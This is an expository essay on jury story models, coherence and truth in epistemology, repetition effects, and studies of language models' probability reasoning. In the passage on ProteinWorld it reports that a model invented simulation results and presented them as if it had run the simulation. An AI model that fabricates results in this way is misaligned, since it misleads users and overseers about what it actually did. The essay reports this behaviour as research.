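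Bayesians object that the comparison can pick the wrong winner. Suppose the plaintiff's story has a probability of 0.49 and the defendant's only story has a probability of 0.2. The plaintiff's story is much more plausible, but the remaining 0.31 belongs to other ways in which the defendant might not be liable, so the probability that the plaintiff's claim is false is 0.51. Allen and Pardo can answer that jurors may consider explanations neither side has offered and may treat several of them as a group. But jurors who do that thoroughly are in effect adding up probabilities. Bayesians also argue that if plausibility follows probability, the theory adds little to theirs, and if it doesn't, courts will sometimes favour the less likely account.

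In practice, the dispute is about whether people could do better by trying to calculate probabilities. Few of the probabilities in a murder trial are known, and the earlier experiments with cabs and urns don't suggest that jurors would combine them well if they were. Stories also suit criminal trials because, as Pennington and Hastie note, the conditions the law cares about, such as a person's state of mind and actions, correspond closely to the parts of a story. In a chapter for Klein's *Decision Making in Action* (1993), they contrast this with economic forecasting. They cite the computer scientist Christopher Riesbeck's finding that novices reason about the economy as if it were a story about people pursuing goals, and go wrong because there are too many goals and interactions to follow.

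The psychological findings support a narrower criticism of relative plausibility. Comparing stories is a reasonable method if each story's plausibility depends on the evidence for it, but the Johnson experiment showed that plausibility also depends on the order in which a lawyer presents the evidence. Hastie and Pennington warn judges that jurors give too much weight to how consistent and plausible a story is and too little to the credibility of its sources. A story supported by several independent witnesses deserves more trust than an equally good story that rests on a single doubtful witness.

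### Mock trials and a real one

Almost all of this research used mock trials, in which the verdicts had no real consequences. The participants were students, volunteers from jury pools or, in some recent work, jurors simulated with language models. Pennington and Hastie mostly studied individuals before any discussion, so their results provide little evidence about what happens when twelve people with different stories have to agree. They also acknowledge that they had not tested extremely violent or racially charged cases, and that a few of their mock jurors did not seem to follow the whole process.

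Research on civil cases gives some idea of how widely the model applies. In *What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008), 20 students thought aloud as they decided whether companies should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a narrative summary of the evidence, three relied mainly on the legal conditions, and two did neither. Those who held a company liable usually attributed a motive to it, most often corporate greed. Only one of the 20 considered every condition in the judge's instructions. Most of the students therefore built a story, which is the model's first stage, but almost none carefully matched it to the law.

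Hastie and Pennington's essay on the murder trial of O.J. Simpson, the former American football star whom a jury acquitted in 1995, shows a problem with applying the model to a known verdict. The prosecution told one continuous story with a timeline. The defence told several partial ones, including one about professional killers and one about police officers planting blood. The prosecution's story seems to have had the advantage in coverage and completeness. Hastie and Pennington explain the acquittal by plausibility, arguing that Black Americans' experience of the police made the story of planted evidence easier for Black jurors to believe. They maintain that the model would have predicted the outcome "if it had been given the relevant inputs".

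That may be so, but a conviction would have been just as easy to explain, by pointing to the prosecution's timeline and the gaps in the defence's stories. The model lists several things that make a story convincing but doesn't specify how much each one counts, so once the verdict is known, there is nearly always one that favoured the winning side. The two psychologists call their discussion speculative and admit that they had only sketchy information about the jurors. Their account of the acquittal is itself a coherent story written after the verdict, so the evidence for the model has to come from the experiments, where they made their predictions before seeing the results.

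## Agreeing witnesses: when coherence is evidence of truth

Jurors are often right to trust a story whose parts support one another, especially when the parts come from different people. In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis described the clearest case, in which several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story. Each report deserves little belief by itself, and the story may be improbable initially, but the agreement can still make it very probable. His reason, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, was that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A mistaken witness could tell any of many false stories, so two mistaken witnesses would seldom tell the same one.

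Lewis thought that memories support each other in the same way. *The Impossibility of Coherence* (Olsson, 2005) quotes him as saying that something he seems to remember from age five may deserve little trust, but that if enough such memories fit together, it can become highly probable that the events happened.

### Ten suspects

Suppose a crime has ten equally likely suspects. A witness names the culprit with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks evenly among the other nine, so the probability of naming any particular innocent suspect is 0.6/9, or about 0.067. If the witness names Ray, one of the suspects, the likelihood ratio for his guilt is 0.4/0.067, or 6. The prior odds that Ray did it are 1 to 9, and the report raises them to 6 to 9, a probability of 0.4. If a second witness, who has not spoken to the first, also names Ray, the odds become 36 to 9 and the probability 0.8. A third such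 report would raise the probability to 0.96.

The result depends on how the witnesses came to agree. The table shows what to expect from two witnesses over 100 such crimes.

| Second witness | Crimes where the two agree | Crimes where they agree on the culprit | Probability that the suspect they agree on is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |
| Copies the first half the time | 60 | 28 | 0.47 |
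| Always copies the first | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |
| Independent, but both merely guess | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A second witness who always copies the first adds no evidence. Copying even half the time removes most of the benefit of a second report, because agreement then comes from copying much more often than from independent reports.

The witnesses are independent here if, once we know who committed the crime, learning what one said tells us nothing more about what the other will say. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that one such report can still help us predict the other. The chance that the second witness will name Ray is 0.1 before anyone speaks and 0.2 after the first witness names him, because Ray is now more likely to be guilty.

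Each witness also needs some initial credibility, but not much. The witnesses in the example are wrong more often than they are right, but their reports still count as evidence because 0.4 is higher than the 0.1 that Ray started with. A guesser's report has a likelihood ratio of one, so no number of such reports would change the odds.

Lewis's argument also assumes that mistaken witnesses tend to name different people. Suppose Ray has a criminal record, and half of all mistaken witnesses name him for that reason. If he is innocent, each witness names him with probability 0.3, so a report against him has a likelihood ratio of only 0.4/0.3. Two independent reports raise the probability of his guilt to about 0.16 instead of 0.8. Agreement is weak evidence for a story that mistaken people would also find plausible. Several copies of one language model may share mistakes in this way.

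### BonJour's coherent systems

In 1985 the philosopher Laurence BonJour based a theory of justified belief on cases like Lewis's. He wanted to solve an old puzzle about reasons. Lucy believes she will pass an exam because she believes she has prepared well. She needs a reason for that second belief too, and then a reason for that reason. It seems that the chain must continue forever, run in a circle, or end in beliefs that need no support. BonJour answered that coherence justifies a person's beliefs as a system, and that each belief is justified by belonging to that system, not by its place in a chain. This view is known as coherentism.

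A novel can be coherent without being true, so BonJour gave a special role to beliefs that people form without inference, as when someone looks up and finds herself believing that a bus is coming. These beliefs act as witnesses. He argued that if many of them arise independently and still agree, their truth eventually becomes the only available explanation for their agreement.

BonJour went further than Lewis by claiming that the witnesses need no initial credibility. The two guessers show why this claim fails. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that if independent witnesses make the same claim, and each report alone is no evidence for it, then the reports together are no evidence either. Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims, such as one who says that Robert has a gun and another who says that he is a professional criminal.

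Huemer later changed his mind about what his proof had shown, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* he argues that coherentists can accept a weaker kind of independence. Suppose each of two witnesses accuses Ray half the time, whether or not he is guilty, but they both accuse him 40% of the time if he is guilty and 10% if he is innocent. One accusation alone then provides no evidence of guilt, while two together have a likelihood ratio of 4.

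Huemer noticed that these numbers have an odd consequence. Both witnesses also stay silent 40% of the time if Ray is guilty and 10% of the time if he is innocent, so their silence would be just as strong evidence against him as their accusations. Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless report as one that provides no evidence when the other witness fails to back it up. But on that definition, the first accusation raises the probability of guilt before anyone asks the second witness, since the second may agree, so it has the initial credibility Lewis asked for. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible.

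Lewis's more modest position also has a gap. He thought we need not know how credible our memories are, as long as they have some credibility and agree well enough. Olsson objects that the degree of credibility matters. If the two witnesses named the culprit with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4, their agreement on Ray would give a 0.36 probability that Ray was the culprit, and we could not tell the difference from the reports alone.

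Independence is also doubtful when the witnesses are one person's memories or opinions. Huemer (2006), reviewing Olsson's *Against Coherence*, agrees that memories influence one another, since someone who remembers one thing becomes more likely to "remember" others that fit it. The mock jurors who decided the Quest libel case changed their opinions on several unrelated questions to suit one verdict. By the end, each juror's opinions agreed, but much of that agreement arose because the opinions had influenced one another.

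### A more coherent story with more to get wrong

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that adding to a set of beliefs can make it more coherent but less probable. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example. A detective has good evidence that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness says he was two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that the witness saw Dunnit's identical twin. Adding this belief removes the conflict and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But the larger set is less likely to be entirely true, because it contains all the old beliefs and one more that could be false.

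This is the conjunction rule again, and the mathematics is indisputable. Merricks replies that the rule is the wrong test. People want true beliefs, and someone who wanted only to avoid any false belief should believe almost nothing. The detective mainly wants to know whether Dunnit did it, and discovering the twin makes that more probable.

Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson found a different weakness in Klein and Warfield's argument, which compares the probabilities of the claims as if nobody had reported them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with a simpler case. Jane reports that Tweety is a bird, and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. The two claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains both. A fair comparison must take into account that Rick made his report.

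To see how much this matters, suppose Tweety is one of 1,000 animals, and each informant makes their report with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false.

| Kind of animal | Number | Expected number for which Jane and Carl make their reports | Expected number for which Rick does too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguin | 8 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Other flightless bird | 2 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Flying bird | 290 | 23.2 | 2.3 |
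| Flightless, not a bird | 600 | 48.0 | 4.8 |
| Flying, not a bird | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 78.6 | 11.4 |

With two reports, the probability that both are true is 6.4 out of 78.6, or 0.08. With three, the probability that all are true is 4.1 out of 11.4, or 0.36. The longer story is more coherent than the shorter one and more than four times as probable. If Jane or Carl had merely guessed that Tweety might be a penguin, adding the guess could only have lowered the story's probability, as in the forecasts about the firm. Klein and Warfield's argument therefore holds for details made up to improve a story, but it can fail for details that have their own evidence.

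### Putting a number on coherence

To say whether more coherence means more truth, philosophers had to define degrees of coherence. Lewis's definition requires only that each claim in a set gain support from the rest, so a set can qualify even when its claims are very unlikely to all be true. Olsson imagines a town where all and only students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few students are in their eighties. The claims that a suspect from this town is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds pass Lewis's test.

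In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed dividing the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if they were unrelated:

coherence of A and B = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

For more than two claims, the denominator is the product of all their separate probabilities. A value of 1 means the claims are independent, and a higher value means they support each other. The story of the firm, its founder and its lenders scores 0.09 / (0.15 × 0.15) = 4.

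An alternative, the overlap measure, divides P(A and B) by P(A or B), the probability that at least one is true. It gives the firm's story 0.09/0.21, or about 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures differ when witnesses agree completely. If both name Ray, out of ten suspects, Shogenji's measure gives 10. If both name only the same three suspects as possible culprits, it gives about 3.3. The overlap measure gives 1 in both cases. Olsson suggests that the overlap measure reflects how much witnesses agree, while Shogenji's reflects how striking their agreement is.

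### Why no measure always follows the truth

Philosophers hoped to find a measure of coherence on which the more coherent of two sets of reports would always be more probable, all else being equal. Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a proof in 2003 that no such measure exists, and Olsson published a different one in 2005. Both proofs hold even when the witnesses are independent and individually credible, the conditions under which coherence should be the best evidence of truth.

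Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give an example with three witnesses, each reporting a different claim. Let a₀ be the prior probability that all three claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. If each report has likelihood ratio L, then

P(all true, given the reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁/L + a₂/L² + a₃/L³)

The formula divides by L once for every witness who would have to be mistaken. The next table applies it to two sets of claims.

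| | All true | One false | Two false | Three false | Probability after the reports, L = 10 | Probability after the reports, L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Second set | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.15 |

Good witnesses, with L at 10, seldom make two mistakes, so the main risk is a single false claim, which is more likely in the first set. Poor witnesses often make two, which counts against the second set because it has a 0.70 chance of containing exactly two false claims. A measure of coherence uses only the probabilities of the claims, which are the same whoever reports them. Any ranking it gives will therefore be wrong for one kind of witness, and a tie would be wrong for both.

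Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who say the same thing. Each is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or a guesser, and nobody knows which. If the claim has prior probability h, then after both reports it has probability

(h + r(1 − h))² / (h + r²(1 − h))

If two witnesses name the same suspect and r is 0.5, that suspect is guilty with probability 0.93 when there are ten equally likely suspects and 0.90 when there are two. If r is 0.2, the probabilities are 0.58 and 0.69, so the named suspect is now more likely to be guilty when there are only two. Guessers seldom agree when there are ten suspects, so agreement is a good sign that the witnesses are reliable. But when there are two, each suspect starts out more likely to be guilty. Which effect is larger depends on r, which no measure of the claims alone takes into account.

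Shogenji's measure gives the two crimes values of 10 and 2, so it must rank them wrongly for one value of r. The overlap measure avoids this by giving both crimes a value of 1, but Olsson has another example against it. Suppose two people watch a die roll and both report a one. In a second case, 100 people watch, 99 report a one, and the last reports "one or two". The overlap is perfect only in the first case, yet the second gives much better reason to believe the die showed a one.

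The theorems don't change the original calculation, in which two independent witnesses raise the probability of Ray's guilt from 0.1 to 0.8. They show that no single scale of coherence would let someone determine which of any two stories is more probable without considering how reliable the sources are.

### What defenders of coherence reply

One reply from Olsson's critics is that he does not keep "everything else equal", because he compares claims with different prior probabilities. Schupbach (2015), in *The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions*, shows that claims scoring higher on Shogenji's measure are more likely to all be true if three things stay the same: the product of the claims' separate probabilities, the probability of getting those reports, and the probability that each witness reports a true claim. Olsson would not allow the first to be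 held fixed, because it is part of Shogenji's formula and so not separate from coherence. Schupbach answers by analogy that a researcher who wants to know whether diet causes lung cancer must control for smoking, even though smoking affects what people eat.

The analogy is fair, but Schupbach's result is modest. Once those three quantities are fixed, Bayes' rule allows only the prior probability that all the claims are true to vary, and Shogenji's measure rises and falls with that probability. The result therefore follows almost directly from what Schupbach holds constant, and few real comparisons between stories would meet his conditions.

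Bovens and Hartmann instead give up the assumption that we can always say which of two sets is more coherent. Their *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* ranks one set above another only if it does at least as well at every level of witness reliability. If the order depends on how reliable the witnesses are, as in their own example, they leave the sets unranked.

Other defenders claim only that coherence is usually a good guide to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost every established measure, the more coherent set was also the more probable one in most cases. Hartmann and Trpin's *Why Coherence Matters* (2023) proposes a new measure that tracks truth better than other measures do. Most people want only this kind of guide from coherence, and the impossibility proofs don't rule it out. How often it works for a given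 juror or reader depends on how closely their sources resemble the independent, partly reliable ones in the models.

Huemer questions whether coherence depends only on what people claim. Two witnesses who each accuse Ray once make the same claims as one witness who accuses him twice, so any measure based only on content must give both cases the same score. Yet only the first case provides a second piece of evidence. Huemer concludes that coherence must depend partly on where the reports come from. Anyone who still defines it by content alone has to accept that some coherence is worthless as evidence.

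### Hearing the same witness twice

People often respond to repetition as if it were a second witness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In three sessions two weeks apart, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) had students rate plausible statements on a seven-point scale for how likely they were to be true. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of new statements stayed about level. Repetition gave the students no new evidence that the statements were true.

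The usual explanation is that people process a familiar statement more easily and take that ease as a sign of truth. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false claims, such as that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots, more believable even to people who knew the correct facts.

Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that ease of processing is a valid sign of truth if most of the statements a person meets are true. People who describe the same world correctly also tend to repeat each other, while their mistakes may differ. This is Lewis's reason for trusting witnesses who agree. Ease is not a valid sign of truth when the repetitions all come from one source.

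Foster and colleagues (2012) tested whether people notice that difference. Participants watched a video of a crime and then read eyewitness reports containing false details. The details appeared in one report or in three, and the reports came from one eyewitness or from three. Repetition made participants more likely to accept the false details, but the number of eyewitnesses had no effect. By the calculation for the ten suspects, the number of eyewitnesses should have accounted for nearly all of the increase.

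Retold stories are even harder to judge, because each teller really is a different person. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave people several news articles that agreed with each other and relied either on different primary sources or all on the same one. Readers were about equally confident in both cases, even right after saying that independent sources deserve more belief. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found that readers did better when the experimenters made it clear that the primary sources had used separate data. Some readers in the 2019 study may have doubted that different experts were independent.

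Retelling can also make a story look better confirmed than independent witnesses would. In the ten-suspect example, the independent witnesses agreed on only 20 crimes out of 100, while the witness who always copied agreed on every one. People who heard the same account can agree on every detail, which eyewitnesses to an event usually don't. If each teller also removes a contradiction or supplies a missing motive, the story becomes more coherent as it spreads, although nobody has learned anything new about what happened.

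## Language models on familiar and reworded probability problems

The Linda problem is one of the most retold stories in psychology, usually with the correct answer included, so it probably appears many times in the text that language models learn from. A model that answers it correctly may have learned the conjunction rule or only which answer goes with this question. Researchers try to tell which by changing the wording while keeping the logic the same. They also test whether models do better when they write out a chain of thought before answering.

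### Models from 2020 to 2024

Binz and Schulz (2023) found that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, made the usual human mistake on the Linda problem. Later models often answered correctly. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked whether those models were applying the rule or reacting to familiar words. They gave nine models pairs of problems that differed only in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer.

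In one set of 400 problems, the conjunction included a detail that either fitted the description or didn't. Kai, for example, is a community leader of Pacific Islander descent, passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. One version asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who takes part in cultural preservation organisations. The other version replaces the organisations with learning to play the ukulele. This is an odd choice for an irrelevant detail, since the instrument comes from Hawaii. The right answer to both versions is "law enforcement worker".

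Jiang and colleagues looked only at the pairs in which a model got one version right and the other wrong. If a is the number of pairs where it was right only with the irrelevant detail, and b the number where it was right only with the fitting one, the test is

z = (a − b) / √(a + b)

If the detail made no difference, a and b would be about equal and z would be close to zero. If a were 60 and b were 20, for example, z would be 40/√80, or about 4.5. Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2. In almost every combination of model and prompt, the fitting detail caused significantly more errors. Telling the models to think step by step did not remove the difference.

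Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models do not really reason. But people also make this mistake more often when the detail fits, so the models' errors resemble human ones, which is compatible with several explanations. Some of the problems are also poor tests. In one, Michelle is hungry and finds her refrigerator empty, and the longer option is that she will buy food because she found nothing to eat at home. The added reason repeats part of the story, so a model that picks this option breaks the rule but makes little error about what Michelle will do.

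Another of their experiments is better evidence of memorisation. Before each of 500 new problems, they showed the models a solved example, either the Linda problem or a rewritten version about someone called Bob. All the models did worse after the Bob example than after the Linda one. The name "Linda" seems to cue what the models learned about the fallacy from their training text. A model that depends on this cue has learned something useful about conjunctions but would rarely apply it, because few real questions mention Linda.

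Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, left out descriptions altogether. They asked four models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, for probabilities concerning 24 pairs of events, such as a random day in England being rainy and being cold. They then combined the answers in sums that should equal zero, as Costello and Watts had done with people. One of these is

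P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0

The models' errors followed the human pattern. The average stayed near zero when a sum added as many probabilities as it subtracted, rose above zero when it added one more, and rose further when it added two more. Answers produce this pattern when something pulls all of them towards the middle of the scale. Costello and Watts attributed the pull to noise in memory. Zhu and Griffiths prefer a model in which a judge imagines a small number of cases, N, and blends the result with a prior assumption that probabilities are moderate:

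average estimate = (N × P + β) / (N + 2β)

Here P is the probability the judge would report after imagining endless cases, and β is the strength of the prior assumption. With N at 8 and β at 1, the estimate is 0.8 × P + 0.1, the same as the noise formula gives at a noise level of 0.1. The sum above would then be 0.1, because it adds the 0.1 term twice and subtracts it once. Because the two theories can predict identical averages, Zhu and Griffiths could not distinguish between them with these data. The larger models' results were closer to zero, but none was fully consistent. A random day in England involves no story, so a preference for good stories does not explain this kind of probabilistic incoherence.

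Bini, Cong and colleagues compared generations of models more directly in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (latest draft January 2026), testing twelve models from 2022 to 2024. Each model answered 16 questions from research on human biases, 100 times each. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered each of the ten belief questions rationally most of the time. Its smaller version did so on five, and its predecessor on two. Across models from four companies, the large recent ones were about 41 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to answer a belief question rationally.

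All four large recent models got the conjunction question right every time. Three of them also got the base-rate question right every time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus never did, but only 10% of its answers matched the usual human mistake. Bini and colleagues suggest that larger models learn statistical truths better because they have more data and computing power. But the questions came from famous papers, so larger models may also have memorized more of the answers. Also, 100 correct responses to one conjunction question don't show how well a model would answer others.

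### Jev and an adapted Linda problem

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) compared the original question with an adapted one. They tested Jev, a TypeSafe model that chooses between given options and returns a probability for each. It writes no text, so it has no chain of thought. Software can act on its answers directly, for instance by handling a customer's request if the probability is high enough and passing it to a person otherwise. TypeSafe calls Jev a "System One" model, after the psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking.

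Both versions of the question asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered each version 500 times, with the order of the options reversed half the time.

| Version | Position of the correct answer | Correct responses | Average probability Jev gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic | First | 250 of 250 | 93.6% |
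| Classic | Second | 250 of 250 | 86.5% |
| Adapted | First | 0 of 250 | 2.9% |
| Adapted | Second | 0 of 250 | 2.2% |

Jev also returned a confidence of about 95% in its wrong answers. This figure gives no information beyond the probabilities, because with two options Jev's confidence is twice the higher probability minus one.

To see whether the result on the adapted question was a fluke, Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more conjunction tasks that varied in topic, language, grammar and how plausible the added event was. Jev again answered each one 500 times. It broke the rule in 54% of the 15,000 responses. It was right 52% of the time when the conjunction came second and 40% of the time when it came first. In two tasks, reversing the options changed its answers from always wrong to always right.

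Jev was wrong every time on nine tasks and right every time on eleven, so its 46% success rate was not the result of guessing. Its answers were consistent for a given wording and changed when the wording did. The 15,000 responses are therefore evidence about only 30 tasks. The 54% error rate depends on which tasks the researchers wrote, so it is not a general error rate and should not be compared with people's error rate on the Linda problem.

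The contrast between Jev's perfect score on the classic Linda problem and its performance on the adapted version is what one would expect if Jev had memorised the answer, but Imperatrice and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove this. Memorisation cannot explain why Jev did so well on eleven of the new tasks. Jev also answered reworded versions of three verbal trick questions correctly all 1,500 times, so rewording does not always lead it to the wrong answer. The adaptation may have made the conjunction more tempting for some other reason, and finding out would require changing one feature at a time, as Jiang and colleagues did with Linda's name.

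The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Jev has no such step in which it could work out that the people in that occupation include all the activists in it. People might also answer differently if they first wrote down how the two groups overlap instead of choosing quickly.

Jev's probabilities can also be inconsistent when no option is a conjunction. Li, He and Li (2026) tested this in *Beyond Calibration* with 160 texts that could each have one of three labels. They asked Jev whether a given label was right and, in a separate request, whether it was not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run with its reasoning switched off, the average error was 0.122 when the model wrote out its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers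 calculated them from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". With the second method, the model rejected both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs.

Jev's probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average instead of 1. Some of the excess must come from a bias towards "yes". A pull towards 0.5 could account for the total, since the noise formula gives 1.14 at a noise level of 0.14. But the formula also predicts that the probabilities of a statement and its negation will add up to 1 on average, and Jev's added up to 1.05.

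### Whether longer reasoning reduces bias

If fast judgment is the problem, reasoning for longer should help. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 short business scenarios covering six biases, five scenarios for each. In an anchoring scenario, for example, an irrelevant number may pull the model's estimate towards itself. Each scenario had one version with the biasing feature and one without, and the models answered on a scale of 7 or 11 options. The bias score was

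s = k × (average answer with the feature − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

where k is 1 or −1, so that a positive score always means a shift in the direction people usually go. If an anchor moves the average answer from option 5 to option 7 on an 11-point scale, the score is 2/10, or 0.2.

Kraishan sent 12,350 requests to seven models from four companies, some with reasoning and some without. For four of the models, the requests also set a maximum length for the chain of thought, measured in tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model writes one at a time). Kraishan recorded how many tokens the models used, and the setting had little effect for most models.

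| Model | Average tokens, limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,436 |

GPT-5.1 used the same number of tokens at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when told not to. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens used instead of the limit requested.

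Bias did not reliably fall in any model as its reasoning grew longer. The reasoning models were also no less biased than their counterparts without reasoning. Their bias scores, ignoring direction, were 0.031 larger on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074), so the true difference could easily be zero. Anchoring was the only bias that ran in the human direction. Four of the others ran the opposite way in all seven models. With so few scenarios, only the reversal for framing, where the wording presents the same outcome as a gain or a loss, was statistically reliable.

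These results cover a narrow range of reasoning. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned noticeably longer when the limit was raised, and it is a small model that stopped after a few hundred tokens. The models were roughly a year old or older at the time of the study, and five scenarios per bias can reveal only large effects. None of the scenarios involved conjunctions or base rates. The study gives good reason to doubt that a longer chain of thought removes every kind of bias, but it doesn't show whether a model that reasons would still rate "feminist bank teller" as more likely than "bank teller".

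### Updating on stated numbers

Reasoning made a large difference in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026), where the models had something to calculate. The researchers built a game called ProteinWorld, in which a model has to identify which of eight proteins it has been given. The model runs up to six experiments and states a probability for every protein after each one. The prompt gives the prior probabilities and describes how likely each result is for each protein, so Bayes' rule determines the correct probabilities. A program generates new proteins, properties and experiments for each world, so no model can have memorised a solution.

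Filbry and colleagues measured the distance between the correct probabilities, p, and the model's, q, by adding up the following over all the proteins:

p × ln(p/q)

The total is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match. Suppose only two proteins are left and the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. A model that answers 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.19. A model that settles on the more likely protein and gives the other a one-in-a-million chance scores about 2.3. A model therefore scores much worse for committing to one account too early than for staying undecided.

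With reasoning switched off, all five models strayed far from Bayes' rule after a few experiments. Some newer models often named the most likely protein but gave it far too much or too little probability. By the end of the game, the models gave the true protein a probability at least 30 points lower than did a program that followed Bayes' rule and chose its own experiments. Three of the five models could also reason, and with reasoning on, their distance from the correct answer fell almost to zero however many experiments they ran. Their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. They often found the right answer and then rechecked it for thousands of tokens, using many times more reasoning than GPT-5.1 did in Kraishan's study.

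A harder version of the game has no exact formula, and the practical way to find the probabilities is to simulate many cases on a computer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the problem up correctly and wrote that it needed a simulation. It had no way to run one, so in some cases it invented results and reported them as if it had. The steps in such a chain of thought follow a sound method in a sensible order, and the conclusion follows from them, so someone judging it by its coherence would have little reason to doubt it. When Filbry and colleagues let the model run Python code, it ran the simulation and nearly matched the correct probabilities.

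They also looked for contradictions in models' forecasts of real events. A person who gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, and 50 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and always pay a dollar, so the person is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and it is possible whenever probabilities break the basic rules. One of the three rules they tested, a more general form of the conjunction rule, was that an event cannot be more probable than another event that includes it.

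When Filbry and colleagues put related questions to a model in separate conversations, they could usually construct a Dutch book from more than half of the sets of answers. When they asked the same questions in one conversation, they could do so for 10% of the sets from Gemini 2.5 Pro and for only one set in 30 from Gemma-4-31B, a smaller Google model. The models can evidently apply the rule when both questions appear together, and people, too, are often more consistent when they see both. But someone who asks a model about a flood today, and next week asks about an earthquake that causes a flood, may still get two answers that cannot both be right.

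The results of Filbry and colleagues don't contradict Kraishan's. In ProteinWorld the prompt contains every number the model needs, and a long chain of thought lets it do the arithmetic. In the business scenarios there is no calculation to cancel out the anchor, and reasoning about the scenario keeps the irrelevant number in the text. The Linda problem falls between the two because it has no numbers, but a model can solve it by noticing that one group contains the other.

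### New problems for recent models

For *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) wrote new base-rate and conjunction problems and gave them to models that were current in late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Within each set of base-rate problems, only the base rate changed. For a test that detects 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of the others, the correct answer is 8% when the base rate is 1%, 50% when it is 10%, and 79% when it is 30%. A model that ignores the base rate gives the same answer all three times, so comparing its answers reveals the neglect, as comparing the two groups of engineers and lawyers did.

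Most base-rate problems of this form are now easy for such models. Jhang reports that performance hit a ceiling in development tests, before the main study began. In later experiments, prompting the model to break the update into short arithmetic steps brought its error close to the lowest possible. More elaborate requests did worse. Asking a model to weight several estimates, instead of just listing them, added 2.75 percentage points to its average error.

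For the conjunction problems, Jhang wrote 20 personality sketches and 15 pairs of events. One sketch describes Tomasz, who is 34, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a list of every bird he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. That estimate is sensible in itself, but it would break the conjunction rule if the model gave a lower probability for truck driving alone. Jhang sometimes asked for the probabilities in separate requests and sometimes all at once, because a model given the questions together can take into account how they are related.

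Jhang registered 45 predictions about five kinds of bias before the main study. The results supported 11 of them, but only one effect exceeded the minimum size that Jhang had set in advance as worth caring about. That effect concerned how a model judges an outcome after learning that it has happened, not conjunctions or base rates. However, some predictions compared two ways of asking a question. For those, a small effect could mean that a model makes few mistakes or that it makes about as many with one way of asking as with the other.

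Jhang also cites Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), who asked GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, and human participants to rate probabilities. They found violations in 18.8% of GPT-5's judgments and 58.5% of the people's. If these rates hold for other questions, models like GPT-5 still make such mistakes, but about a third as often as people do.

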